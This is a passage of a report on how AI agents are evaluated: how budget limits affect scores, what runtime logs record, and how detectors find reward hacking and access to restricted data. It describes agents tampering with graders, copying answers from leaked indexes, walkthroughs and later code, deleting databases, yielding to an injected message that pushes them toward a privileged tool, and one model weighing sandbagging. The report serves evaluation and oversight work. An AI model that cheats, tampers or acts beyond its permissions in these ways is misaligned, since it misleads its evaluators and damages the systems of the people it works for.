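A faster agent also gets more attempts within a time limit. The 360 runs produced 3,501 candidate inputs, nearly ten per run, and the agent could use the result of one attempt to improve the next. Speed is part of an agent's usefulness to someone who wants crashes by the end of the day, and a time limit measures it properly. The two-hour limit is better for assessing what a model is able to do, though its scores aren't directly comparable with CyberGym results obtained under the one-hour limit.

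Avanesyan and colleagues recorded that STEMBench's one-hour limit stopped 15 of 36 runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro and 14 of 36 by MiMo V2.5, but only 2 of 36 by Gemini 3.7 Flash. DeepSeek still had the highest average score on the physics tasks, at 0.60, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.37. Agents that finished early may have given up. The clock also kept running while the harness waited for a reply, so the companies serving the models may have caused some of the delay.

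A pilot with Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that such cutoffs can lower a model's score. On one task, recognising a type of particle jet, Avanesyan and colleagues raised the time limit from 1 to 2.5 hours, the token limit from one million to two million, and the limits on messages and tool calls from 200 to 500. At low reasoning effort, the score stayed at about 0.80 because the model stopped before it reached the limits. At high effort, the three runs under the original limits averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.93, while the three under the larger limits all scored between 0.937 and 0.946.

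This looks like the effect of fewer cutoffs, but each group has only three runs. The researchers also changed how the harness reached the model, and the fault with the graphics processors may have slowed the earlier runs. They say the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. Even so, the result suggests caution when an evaluator raises the reasoning effort without changing the limits, because the model may think better but finish less often.

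Total tokens matter over a much wider range in cybersecurity. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Folkerts and colleagues (2026) in which agents' performance rose log-linearly across orders of magnitude of token use, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of points. With invented figures, an agent that completes 20% of an attack with one million tokens and 30% with ten million would complete about 40% with a hundred million. Such a curve has no obvious place to stop, and a low score at one million tokens gives little reassurance about an attacker who can pay for a hundred times as many. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore has to choose the budget with that attacker in mind.

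More input at each step doesn't always help. Rao and Jaggi tried limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens per model call and found that quality sometimes fell as the limit rose. Longer prompts can contain more distractions or move the relevant passage to a place where the model uses it less. Their experiments are pilots, mostly with small models, and don't establish whether restricting the input gives better or worse results than using the full text.

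### How a limit changes the log

Evaluators also count what agents try to do during runs, and a limit can change those counts. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a program that sits between an agent and its tools and refuses file deletions without valid permission. The original harness allowed 500 tokens per reply and up to three replies per trial. Claude Sonnet 5 deleted a permitted file in only 25 of the 50 trials where it was legitimately asked to. The harness hadn't recorded why each reply ended, so it was impossible to tell from the log whether the model had declined, failed to understand the request or run out of tokens.

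Leong repeated the trials with fuller logs. One setting reproduced the original conditions, in which the harness limited each reply to 500 tokens and trimmed the model's earlier text to 500 characters before sending it back. Another kept the 500-token limit but returned the full text. A third allowed 4,096 tokens per reply.

| Claude Sonnet 5 | 500 tokens, text trimmed | 500 tokens, full text | 4,096 tokens |
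|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a permitted deletion (of 50) | 26 | 24 | 49 |
| Attempts to use a privileged tool without permission | 14 | 10 | 29 |
| Trials with a reply cut off by the limit (of 200) | 133 | 135 | 0 |

Returning the full text made little difference, which suggests that the token limit was the cause. Allowing six replies instead of three didn't help with the legitimate requests either. Claude apparently needed more tokens in each reply to reach the tool call. The count of 49 successes is lenient because a trial needed only one permitted deletion to succeed. With the larger token limit, Claude removed every file it was asked to in all 17 trials with a narrow request, but in none of the 33 that asked it to clear a whole directory.

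The unauthorised attempts are more relevant to the search for restricted data. In these trials, the agent's material included a message meant to persuade it to use a privileged tool that it had no permission to use. Claude's attempts rose from 14 to 29 with the larger token limit. GPT-5.1 made 53 attempts under the original limit, where none of its replies had reached 500 tokens, and 54 under the larger one. GPT-5.1 therefore made almost four times as many attempts as Claude under the tight limit, but less than twice as many under the larger one.

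The tests used a small set of fixed messages, and Claude's behaviour varied somewhat between sessions, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. Still, a log with few attempted accesses may come from a cautious model or from one whose replies kept ending before it could act. The number of tool calls can also affect the count, since a longer run gives the agent more opportunities to try to reach restricted data. A count of attempts therefore needs to be reported with the limits and the number of incomplete replies.

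### Reporting runs that a limit stopped

The most informative report gives the score at several budgets. Rao and Jaggi use five, each double the one before, which covers a wide range with few tests. They also want results to list every method at every budget, including budgets it exceeds. If a method is missing from the results at 2,000 tokens, readers can't tell whether it failed or wasn't tested.

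An evaluator who can test only one budget should at least report how many runs the limit stopped. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks with a limit of 20 calls. Model A solves 30, ends 5 without an answer and is cut off by the limit on 65. Model B solves 50, submits wrong answers on 45 and is cut off on 5. With unlimited calls, A could score anywhere from 30 to 95, and B from 50 to 55. The scores of 30 and 50 alone don't show how much more uncertain A's result is.

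Leaving out the stopped runs would make the comparison more misleading. A would have solved 30 of its 35 finished tasks, or 86%, and B 50 of 95, or 53%. A would appear far better than B at a budget of 20 only because the calculation left out its difficult tasks. Avanesyan and colleagues exclude runs that fail because of a fault in the harness or an outage at the model's provider, but a run that uses up its budget belongs in the score because the budget is part of the test.

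Scores from repeated attempts need the same care. STEMBench reports both the average and the best of three runs, and on one physics task MiniMax M3 averaged 0.38 but reached 0.94 in its best run. The best score comes from up to three hours of work instead of one, and the agent couldn't have picked that run itself because only the grader had the scores. Five attempts of 20 calls each total 100 calls, but none of them can complete a task that needs 60 calls in a row.

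Evaluators can also reduce how many points an agent loses when it is cut off. STEMBench's prompt includes an instruction to produce a valid submission early and keep it valid while improving it. When time runs out, the harness grades whatever is in the solution folder. In the bicycle task, the agent could first fill the prediction table with each station's average for the same weekday, then replace these figures as its model improved. If the harness graded only formally submitted forecasts, an agent cut off one call before submitting would score zero, even if its forecast was nearly finished.

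Evaluators still need to record how each run ended, even when agents make early submissions. Of the 288 STEMBench runs in the main comparison, 88 scored exactly zero. The harness had marked 15 of these as valid official submissions and 17 as invalid, and had no verdict for the other 56. A zero could mean that the agent submitted nothing usable, or that it submitted a complete solution no better than a trivial guess. To distinguish these cases, evaluators need to report the reason for stopping, the validity of the submission and the score separately.

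## What does a runtime log record?

When a run is cut short, Inspect records the reason as a separate event. According to AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, this event includes the type of limit, such as messages, tokens or time, and its value if it has one. The rest of a runtime log can come from several programs, including the harness, the sandbox's operating system and the proxy that filters its traffic. Each captures only part of what happens, so an evaluator may need several records to understand a single tool call.

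### One failed download, layer by layer

Suppose the bicycle agent's attempt to install cyclecounts failed. The evaluator had meant to let the agent install packages and had put the Python package index on the allowlist. The index only lists the packages, though. A separate file server delivers them, and the evaluator forgot to allow it. The log of the thirty-first call might then contain these invented entries:

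| Layer | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Run, harness version, allowlist version | bike-0417, 2.3.1, 12 |
| Configuration | Allowed destinations | package index |
| Model | Message before the call | "I'll use a library that supports this format." |
| Tool call | Number, time, command | 31, 14:02:06, `pip install cyclecounts` |
| Process | Program, started by, account, exit status | pip, shell, agent, 1 (failure) |
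| Network | Name lookups | package index and file server, both answered |
| Network | Connection to the package index | allowed, 14 kB received |
| Network | Connections to the file server | 6, all refused, 0 kB received |
| Files | New files in the package folder | none |
| Tool result | Last line of output | "Could not download cyclecounts" |

The model layer contains the text the model received and wrote, including its reasoning if the provider returns it. Kirgis and colleagues consider the reasoning especially important because intentions often appear there before the agent acts. In this run's message, the agent gives a reason for wanting the package, but it may also have wanted the missing month's counts and not said so. Even when the reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, it doesn't prove that the agent carried it out.

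The tool call and its result show what the harness sent to the sandbox to run and what text came back. The error message here could come from a broken server or a refused connection. The logged output can also be incomplete. Inspect's sandbox events keep at most 100 lines of a command's output, so they won't include an address that a script prints on line 250.

The process record comes from the operating system and lists each program that started, with its arguments and the account it ran under. It shows that pip, Python's package installer, ran, but not what pip did. A single Python process can also open files and network connections without starting another program, and the process record doesn't list those actions.

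The file record shows that this call added nothing to the package folder. An evaluator can learn this by comparing the folder before and after the call, but that would miss an agent that opened an answer file without changing anything. Recording every file that a program opens would catch this, though it produces a lot of data because Python opens many files whenever it starts. Even a recorded read doesn't prove that the model saw the contents. To prove that, the evaluator has to find the contents in a tool result or trace them in the submission.

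A name lookup translates a server's name into a numerical address. It doesn't prove that a connection followed, and a program that already has the address can connect without a lookup. The connection record gives the destination and the amount of data, but usually not the contents. In this run, pip retried automatically, so one command produced six refused connections. An evaluator would report one attempted access or six, depending on whether they counted commands or connections.

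The configuration explains the refusals, since the file server wasn't on the list. The agent had tried to do something the evaluator meant to allow. With only the transcript, the evaluator might have mistaken the run for an attempt to get around a network ban.

### What a script does when it runs

A reader can mostly tell what `pip install cyclecounts` does from the command itself, but not what `python fill_gaps.py` does. If the agent wrote that script in an earlier tool call, the transcript contains its code, but the script may load other files or build an address at runtime. It may also behave differently from one run to the next.

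*SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents damage the projects they work on, using 13 models and 716 tasks. In one task, the agent has to test a script that updates a database. The script decodes a hexadecimal string, labelled as a "schema digest", into commands that delete two tables. GPT-5.4 and Ling-flash-2.0 both ran the script and lost the tables. GPT-5.4 then inspected the script, recognised the data loss and stopped. Ling-flash-2.0 ran it again and concluded that nobody had set up the database. The command that started the script did not show the deletion, so the evaluator needed a record of the database's state to detect it, and the later messages and tool calls to tell the two models apart.

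SABER's harness keeps two traces of each run. The first lists shell commands, their output and the resulting state changes, such as deleted files. The second lists shell commands and all other tool calls in a single sequence, with their inputs, outputs and state changes.

The second trace matters in tasks where the agent can act without writing a shell command. In one such task, the agent must deal with one project's old files in a shared cache. One tool moves that project's files into quarantine, while a quicker one empties the whole cache and destroys other projects' files. Both tools look like reasonable choices from their names, but in the trace only the call to the quicker one has a deletion attached.

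Some of these state changes are declared in advance rather than observed. For example, the task file for the shared cache specifies that the quicker tool deletes files. A log entry based on this would be wrong if the deletion failed, so checking the cache itself gives better evidence.

The order of events matters too. In 15% to 24% of runs, depending on the type of task, Hu and colleagues found harm that built up through steps that each looked innocent. These figures exclude runs where the agent failed or refused unnecessarily. An evaluator who examined each command separately could have missed much of this harm.

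### Keeping the records outside the sandbox

SABER's harness records each tool call on the host, outside the container that runs the agent's code. If the log were in the container, the code could alter or delete it, perhaps by accident while freeing disk space. An agent with administrator rights could also replace the program that writes the log. And harnesses often delete the sandbox when a run ends, along with anything they haven't copied out.

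A proxy outside the sandbox can record network traffic safely, but processes and files are harder to observe from outside. A monitor on the host can record a container's processes because they share the host's kernel. With a virtual machine, the host can observe disk and network activity but can't easily tell which program caused it, so the evaluator may need a monitor inside the machine. That monitor should send its records out immediately, before the agent's code can erase them.

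A log kept outside the sandbox can still be incomplete. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several faults that Inspect's developers fixed in October. Agent commands could bypass the transcript, and some sandbox events were missing from the log. The logged input to a model also changed when the agent later edited a message.

The changelog also describes a risk in collecting log files from the sandbox. The agent's code could replace a log file with a link to a protected file, which the harness might then read if it has more permissions than the agent. A missing record is weak evidence that nothing happened, unless the evaluator has checked that their version of the harness records that kind of event.

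### Which records answer which question

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, including its instructions, tools and starting files. Execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls, results and errors. The outputs are the submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, the rules it applied and its decision.

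The model's inputs can be hard to reconstruct. The benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions, so an evaluator who saves only the benchmark's prompt may not have everything the model received.

An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent took a capable step in a task it failed may need only the part of the log that records execution. To judge whether installing cyclecounts broke a rule, the evaluator also needs the instructions, because the agent would send the same command with or without permission.

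To tell whether forbidden shortcuts raised the benchmark score, the evaluator needs the outputs as well as the log. Kirgis and colleagues point out that shortcuts found almost entirely in failed runs pose little threat to the score. They may still matter to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with a real system.

The standard of evidence also depends on the question. Database deletion is rare and easy to confirm, so a search for it should miss as few cases as possible, even if people then have to discard false alarms. A claim that some behaviour makes agents fail needs labels with few false positives and few false negatives. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

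### What a final score leaves out

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluator can't safely base a decision about using an agent on its score without also reading the logs, because the score may overstate or understate the agent's ability. They cite agents that changed the evaluation code to report success, and a scoring fault in HCAST, one of METR's task sets, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Many tests also count refusals as failures, so a model that declines a hacking task may look incapable of it.

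An accurate score can still be a poor guide to real work. In a METR study, the software's maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests.

The final result may also not show harmful steps. If one coding agent fails because of a typo and another because it deleted a whole branch of the project, a pass-or-fail grader gives both a zero. Kirgis and colleagues also describe OpenAI's o3 considering in its reasoning whether to underperform on a test of its abilities, then answering honestly, so its final answer was the same as if it had never considered underperforming.

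Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They examined results from 13 models and found faults in 25 of the tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 score (the share of tasks that an agent can be expected to solve five times out of five) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

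The average model solved 10.4 of the 50 original tasks (20.8%) this reliably and 10 of the 25 that remained (40.0%), so the removed tasks had contributed almost nothing but failures. Broken tasks would have this effect, but so would difficult ones, and the search had started with tasks that almost no agent solved. The manual checks make broken tasks the better explanation. A separate team at Amazon had also flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 removed.

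The logs also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had similar scores. In 13 tasks where the customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The ratio is approximate because there were so few tasks, but the difference still matters to an airline whose customers will ask for refunds they aren't entitled to.

Evaluators would probably still need to read logs even if they built better benchmarks. Correcting the airline tasks would help, but someone had to find the faults first, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that any designer can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will discover. Whether an unforeseen shortcut should count as a success is a separate question about scoring.

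### Storing and searching long logs

An Inspect log contains the settings of an evaluation and, for each run, the input, events, output and score. According to AISI's *Log Files*, a log can reach several gigabytes. Much of this is repetition, because each model call includes the conversation so far. If a run makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the inputs to all the calls add up to 5.05 million tokens.

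Newer versions of Inspect store each repeated message once and compress the file more effectively. This makes logs from typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, and logs from longer runs shrink even more. Inspect also saves space by keeping the raw requests to the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors, unless the evaluator asks for all of them. The log would still contain Inspect's version of the input before the bicycle agent's thirty-first call, but probably not the exact request sent to the provider.

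AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout to search these logs. It runs scanners, functions that take something from a transcript and return a result, and AISI says it can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. A scanner can look for a fixed pattern or ask a reviewer model a question. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the model-based scanner removes system messages by default. System messages are standing instructions that often contain the agent's rules, so an evaluator checking whether the agent broke a rule may have to put them back.

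Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, summarises, groups and searches transcripts, according to AISI's *Inspect Extensions*. It can import Inspect's logs, and Transluce's *Inspect* explains how to convert them. Kirgis and colleagues used Docent for the airline study, but they also call for common formats so that other evaluators can repeat an analysis with different tools. A search can find only what is in the files it receives. If the proxy keeps a separate log, searching the bicycle agent's transcript will find pip's error message but not the six refused connections.

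Using a model to read long transcripts is expensive. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, reading 300 transcripts of a million tokens each costs $900. Reading them five times while refining the question costs $4,500, which some evaluators might prefer to spend on more runs.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that the reviewer model needs to read the log only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its conversation at every step. In the example of 100 calls, the agent processed about 50 times as many tokens as a reviewer reading the log once. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the difference in cost is smaller, but reading the log will usually still be much cheaper than producing it. Kirgis and colleagues also expect close reading of a few logs to be more informative than additional runs.

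### Publishing transcripts

Some leaderboards, including those for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, now publish logs with their scores so that other researchers can check how an agent reached its result. But a published log may also contain the task and a working solution, which later models could learn in training or find through a web search. If the bicycle evaluator published the whole log, including the grader's input, it would also be publishing the 1,200 true counts.

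Transcripts can also expose personal information or a company's trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Removing these details requires care because they may be evidence. If the evaluator deleted every server name from the bicycle log, a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had tried to reach the package index or the city's website. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "server A", would conceal less of what happened.

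### Tracing an error found later

Suppose the evaluator discovers, three months after the bicycle run, that version 12 of the allowlist was missing the file server. They need to find every run that used that version, because any of those agents may have failed for lack of a package. In a larger organisation, this can mean searching a large number of runs. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs to find cases where its models had reached real systems.

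A 2026 commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that evaluators should keep a dated record of each run, including the harness version, the network policy in effect, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. The column is about contracts with outside evaluators, but the same record would help an organisation that tests its own models. Without such a record, an evaluator may find that old logs have expired or that someone changed a setting without noting which runs used it.

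The policy in effect can differ from the one the evaluator intended. With Docker's default settings, for example, omitting one line from a configuration file can leave the network open. A harness could check for this by trying to contact a forbidden destination before each run and saving the result.

Inspect can export the configuration of an old run so that an evaluator can repeat the run. It also records changes made while an evaluation is running. AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a function that applies these changes to work out the final settings. If someone later corrects a score, Inspect keeps the original score and records who changed it and why.

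Evaluators also have to decide how long to keep each layer of the log. Process and network records take up a lot of space, so evaluators may want to delete them first. If the bicycle evaluator had kept only the transcripts and configurations, they could still identify the runs that used version 12, but they might not be able to tell whether a script in one of those runs had tried to contact the city's website.

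## How is an attempt to reach the network or restricted data detected?

To find out whether a script tried to contact the city's website, an evaluator can search the log with fixed rules, give it to a reviewer model or read it themselves. Any of these methods may lead to a report that the agent "accessed the network", which is too vague to act on. It could mean that the agent sent a request, that the request got through, that an answer came back or that the agent submitted that answer.

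### Four separate findings

In the bicycle run, each finding would need different evidence:

| Finding | Evidence in the bicycle run |
|---|---|
| Attempted access | The installation command, or a call to the function that fetches hire counts |
| Successful connection | A proxy record of an allowed request with data received |
| Retrieval of an answer | The missing month's counts in a tool result or in a file the agent's code opened |
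| Use of the answer | Predictions for ten stations that equal all 300 true counts |

A forecast that is off by 12.8 hires on average will occasionally match a true count by luck, but not 300 of them.

An agent can reach restricted data without retrieving the answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old SWE-bench Verified logs and found runs in which Claude Opus 4 had opened later changes to a project through its version history. In none of these runs had the model viewed the official fix for the bug it was repairing, although one of the changes altered tests related to the bug and might have helped anyway.

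CAISI had also accidentally left an answer string in a configuration file for a task in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and agents found it. A record of network traffic would not have helped detect this.

### When a download is innocent

CAISI gave the agents in its SWE-bench Verified runs internet access so that they could install the packages their tasks required. OpenAI's o3 used the package installer to download the latest version of a library it was supposed to repair, then read the corrected code. An agent that isn't cheating might run an almost identical command. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to know which package and version the agent installed, which files it opened afterwards and whether its repair resembles the code it read.

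The agent's explanation may not help much. In another run, o3 wrote that it would download the code change from GitHub for "a lesson", and then did so. The code change was the solution to the exercise, but the explanation could seem innocent because programmers do learn from other people's code.

Documentation raises a similar problem. Many evaluators would let an agent look up how a function works, since programmers do this routinely, but the documentation for a later version of a library may describe the behaviour the agent is meant to restore. Whether that counts as restricted data depends on the task's rules, so it makes sense to count visits to documentation separately from searches for a solution.

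### Searching the commands

The simplest detector searches the agent's commands for signs of network use, such as a web address or a download program. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used one to audit ASAP, its framework for testing base models as agents. A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions.

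Six base models each attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times, for 24,000 runs in all. The researchers searched only the part of each step that the harness executes, to avoid flagging a model that mentions a website in its reasoning but never tries to visit it. They then identified which requests seemed to seek a reference solution and which went to documentation.

| Base model (4,000 runs each) | Runs with attempted network access | Apparently seeking a solution | Documentation |
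|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 86 (2.15%) | 9 | 23 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 25 (0.63%) | 5 | 8 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 9 (0.23%) | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9 (0.23%) | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 (0.20%) | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 7 (0.18%) | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 144 (0.60%) | 17 (0.07%) | 41 |

These are counts of attempts. To estimate how much the attempts could have affected the scores, Qin and colleagues assumed that every run that appeared to seek a solution passed only because of the lookup. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B-A3B, nine such runs in 4,000 would have added 0.23 points to the score. The differences between models were much larger, with scores ranging from 7% to 38% on one of the two scaffolds tested.

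The 0.23-point figure is correct only if the requests were sorted correctly. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 7.38% with that scaffold, so nine undeserved passes would be about 3% of its successes. If all 86 of its runs with network attempts had passed because of lookups, the effect would be 2.15 points, or nearly 30% of its successes. This is very unlikely, but an evaluator who relies on the smaller figure should read those 86 runs, which wouldn't take long.

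A search of commands can also miss what a script does when it runs, and this one looked only for attempts to reach the network. ASAP had another possible source of answers, because each base model started from the first three steps of a run by a model with further training. Qin and colleagues also tried longer openings, and some contained parts of the official fix, which a model could have copied without making a network request. The low counts may not carry over to other models or to budgets larger than the 30 steps allowed in these runs.

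Rules can cover local files as well. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* checked every transcript for paths outside the sandbox, moves up to a parent folder, searches of the whole file system and material from the benchmark's answers. The file checks mattered because project files elsewhere on the machine contained the answer keys. The rules also covered web addresses, code libraries that make web requests, and package installations. They flagged none of the 2,944 runs analyzed, which included 16,091 tool calls.

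This is good evidence that the agents stayed within bounds, but it doesn't establish that their answers came from the data. On 18 questions about single-cell biology, Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. In one test, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked which gene identifies a certain type of cell. An agent reported that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway because it had ruled out the other options. No rule about paths or web addresses could detect that, since the agent had done nothing forbidden.

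In an earlier run from the same project, the researchers swapped some of the data to see whether the agent would follow the change. The agent discovered the swap from a file name preserved inside a compressed file. It had permission to open that file, so a rule based on locations would have missed the leak. The researchers then rewrote every data file, including the unaltered ones, with the same program to remove such clues.

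### Replaying a complete log

Rules can establish more when the log includes file access as well as commands. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the evaluation instead of doing the task. The agents had to build data pipelines, search server logs, speed up programs and reconstruct datasets. Each task had an honest solution, but the workspace also contained shortcuts.

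The sandbox had no network access. The harness logged each command, each file the agent read or wrote, and any attempt to use a forbidden location. For protected files, it also recorded a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if the file does. After the run, a program went through the whole log and labelled it using fixed rules. The same log always gets the same labels, so another evaluator with the rules can reproduce the result. This is harder to guarantee with a reviewer model.

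The rules sort exploits into six categories:

- Leakage: the agent takes answers from material near the task that isn't part of it.
- Tampering: it changes the grader, the measurements or other protected files.
- Sequence manipulation: it skips required work, for example by inventing an intermediate result.
- Proxy gaming: it satisfies a format check or a stand-in measure without doing what the measure represents.
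- Special-casing: it writes code that handles only the visible tests.
- Denial of evaluation: it tries to crash or stall the grading.

The leakage category deals most directly with restricted data. One task asks the agent to find certain request identifiers in a 50 MB server log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the task folder, found an index meant for the grader and copied the identifiers from it, finishing in two calls. The rule flags any read of the folder that holds the index. A read alone would show only that the agent retrieved the data, but in this run the copied identifiers also appeared in the submission. Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately, so the run counts as both a success and an exploit.

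The share of evaluations with at least one exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but not its later training, had a rate of 0.6%. These figures combine all six categories, so they greatly overstate how often the agents took restricted data. In the paper's main text, leakage accounts for 24% of exploits and sequence manipulation for 31%. However, a figure caption lists tampering as the second most common category, at 19%, so the breakdown is less certain than the overall rates.

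When one run contains several exploits, the harness records them all but selects one as primary, which also affects the category counts. It selects in a fixed order that puts tampering first and leakage fourth. If an agent read the grader's index and then edited the grader, the primary category would be tampering. An evaluator studying access to restricted data would have to count the secondary categories too.

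The number of exploits the rules find depends on the environment as much as on the model. Thaman removed the stray metadata, protected the grader, varied the intermediate outputs and checked that agents had carried out each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models were the same in both conditions, so the lower rate doesn't mean they had become more honest.

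### Asking a reviewer model

Fixed rules can misclassify actions that are allowed in one context and forbidden in another. A person can usually tell the difference, but reading every transcript takes too long, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. In its SWE-bench Verified logs, for example, the model solved a task by looking up later versions of the code in two of 2,490 runs. A reviewer reading 100 of those runs at random would have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one of the two.

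The tool described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) uses three reviewer models to look for cheating. Each receives a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for labelling the run, and the transcript, including the system messages, tool calls and results. The rubric lists the known ways of cheating on the benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and has an "other" category for anything unexpected. The reviewers can add another label when the cheating led directly to a successful solution.

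The reviewers also see the original score and information about the intended solution, such as the official code fix, so they can compare the submission with what the agent may have copied. The comparison could mislead them, because an agent that works out a short fix independently may write exactly the same lines.

For each category that applies, a reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the reviewers' scores and reports a detection when the average is at least 5. For example, hypothetical scores of 8, 4 and 2 average 4.7, so the run would not count as a detection. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more genuine cases.

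On Cybench, the tool found agents searching the web for walkthroughs that competitors had published after the original contests. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for text formatted like an answer string and submitted the match in its next message. That short stretch of the transcript contains all four findings. CAISI identified three successful cases by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 made both successful lookups of later code.

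*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that such a lookup produced a successful solution in 0.3% of logs for Cybench and 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified. People checked every successful case, so false alarms shouldn't have inflated these figures, but both are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases. The figures cover models from 2025 or earlier. In 4.8% of logs from a third benchmark, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, but crashing a server requires no restricted data.

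The 0.1% is not directly comparable with the 0.07% from the ASAP audit, although both come from SWE-bench Verified. The ASAP figure counts apparent searches for a solution, whether or not they worked. Hamin and Edelman count only tasks solved through a lookup, because their definition of evaluation cheating requires the model to solve the task. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successful ones, although many of the unsuccessful attempts involved guessing an answer string or editing tests rather than looking anything up.

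### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's recall is the share of true cases it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. When true cases are rare, a detector with high recall can still raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose that the 144 runs flagged in the ASAP audit were all the true cases of attempted network access among the 24,000. An evaluator gives every run to a reviewer model with 95% recall, which also flags 2% of innocent runs by mistake. The expected numbers are:

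True alarms: 0.95 × 144 ≈ 137

False alarms: 0.02 × (24,000 − 144) ≈ 477

Precision: 137 / (137 + 477) ≈ 22%

More than three quarters of the alarms would be wrong, even though the reviewer model labelled about 98% of all runs correctly. If the evaluator were looking for the 17 apparent searches for a solution instead, the same error rates would give 16 true alarms and 480 false ones, a precision of about 3%. The raw number of alarms would overstate the number of such searches almost thirtyfold.

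The alarms may still be worth having. If a person needs ten minutes to check a run, 614 alarms take about 100 hours, compared with 4,000 hours for all 24,000 runs. The evaluator could shorten the list by using fixed rules to select which runs go to the reviewer model, but the model would then never receive a case that the rules missed. Without these rules, the evaluator would have to reduce the model's false alarms from 477 to about 15 for nine out of ten alarms to be correct at the same recall.

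A precision measured on one set of logs can also be badly wrong for another. In their airline study, Kirgis and colleagues compared reviewer models with the manual check that had found 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 of the 25 and wrongly flagged nine sound tasks, for a recall of 96% and a precision of 73%. GPT-5 had a recall of 92% and precision of 66%.

Those precisions look respectable only because half the tasks were faulty. Nine false alarms among 25 sound tasks is a false-positive rate of 36%. At that rate, a reviewer model would wrongly flag about 8,600 of the 24,000 runs in the example, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. This isn't a prediction, because finding a download is a different and probably easier job than judging an airline task. But an evaluator has to measure error rates on the kind of logs and behaviour they intend to study.

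### Checking the detector

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, reading some transcripts and gradually turning the question into a rubric of specific conditions. For network access, "did the agent cheat?" might become "did the agent request a page that contained a solution to this task?" Once the rubric is final, people label a sample of runs that the evaluator did not use to develop it. A rubric adjusted to fit familiar transcripts may fail on new ones, so testing it on the familiar ones would make it look better than it is.

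The sample should include both flagged and unflagged runs, because checking flagged runs measures the detector's precision but can't show what it missed. CAISI's check of its reported successes, for example, doesn't measure recall. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false positives, in which the agent had listed a folder without using the metadata it found there. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit.

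Finding no missed exploits in 50 randomly chosen unflagged runs shows only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 6% of unflagged runs contain one. If a proportion p of unflagged runs contain a missed exploit, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n when n is large.

That could matter a lot in this benchmark. At the average exploit rate of 6.5%, 65 of every 1,000 runs would be flagged, and about 61 of those would be real exploits if 94% of the flags were right. If 6% of the other 935 runs contained missed exploits, that would add another 56, and the rules would have found only about half of all the exploits. Their recall is probably much better than that, but a check of 50 unflagged runs is too small to rule out a figure this low.

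The same calculation applies to an audit that flags nothing. For the 2,944 runs in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, the 3/n limit is about 0.1%, so the audit could find nothing even if the true rate were one in a thousand. This limit assumes that the rules catch every case and that the runs are independent. If the rules caught only half of the cases, the limit would double to about 0.2%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because the agents worked repeatedly on versions of the same small set of tasks.

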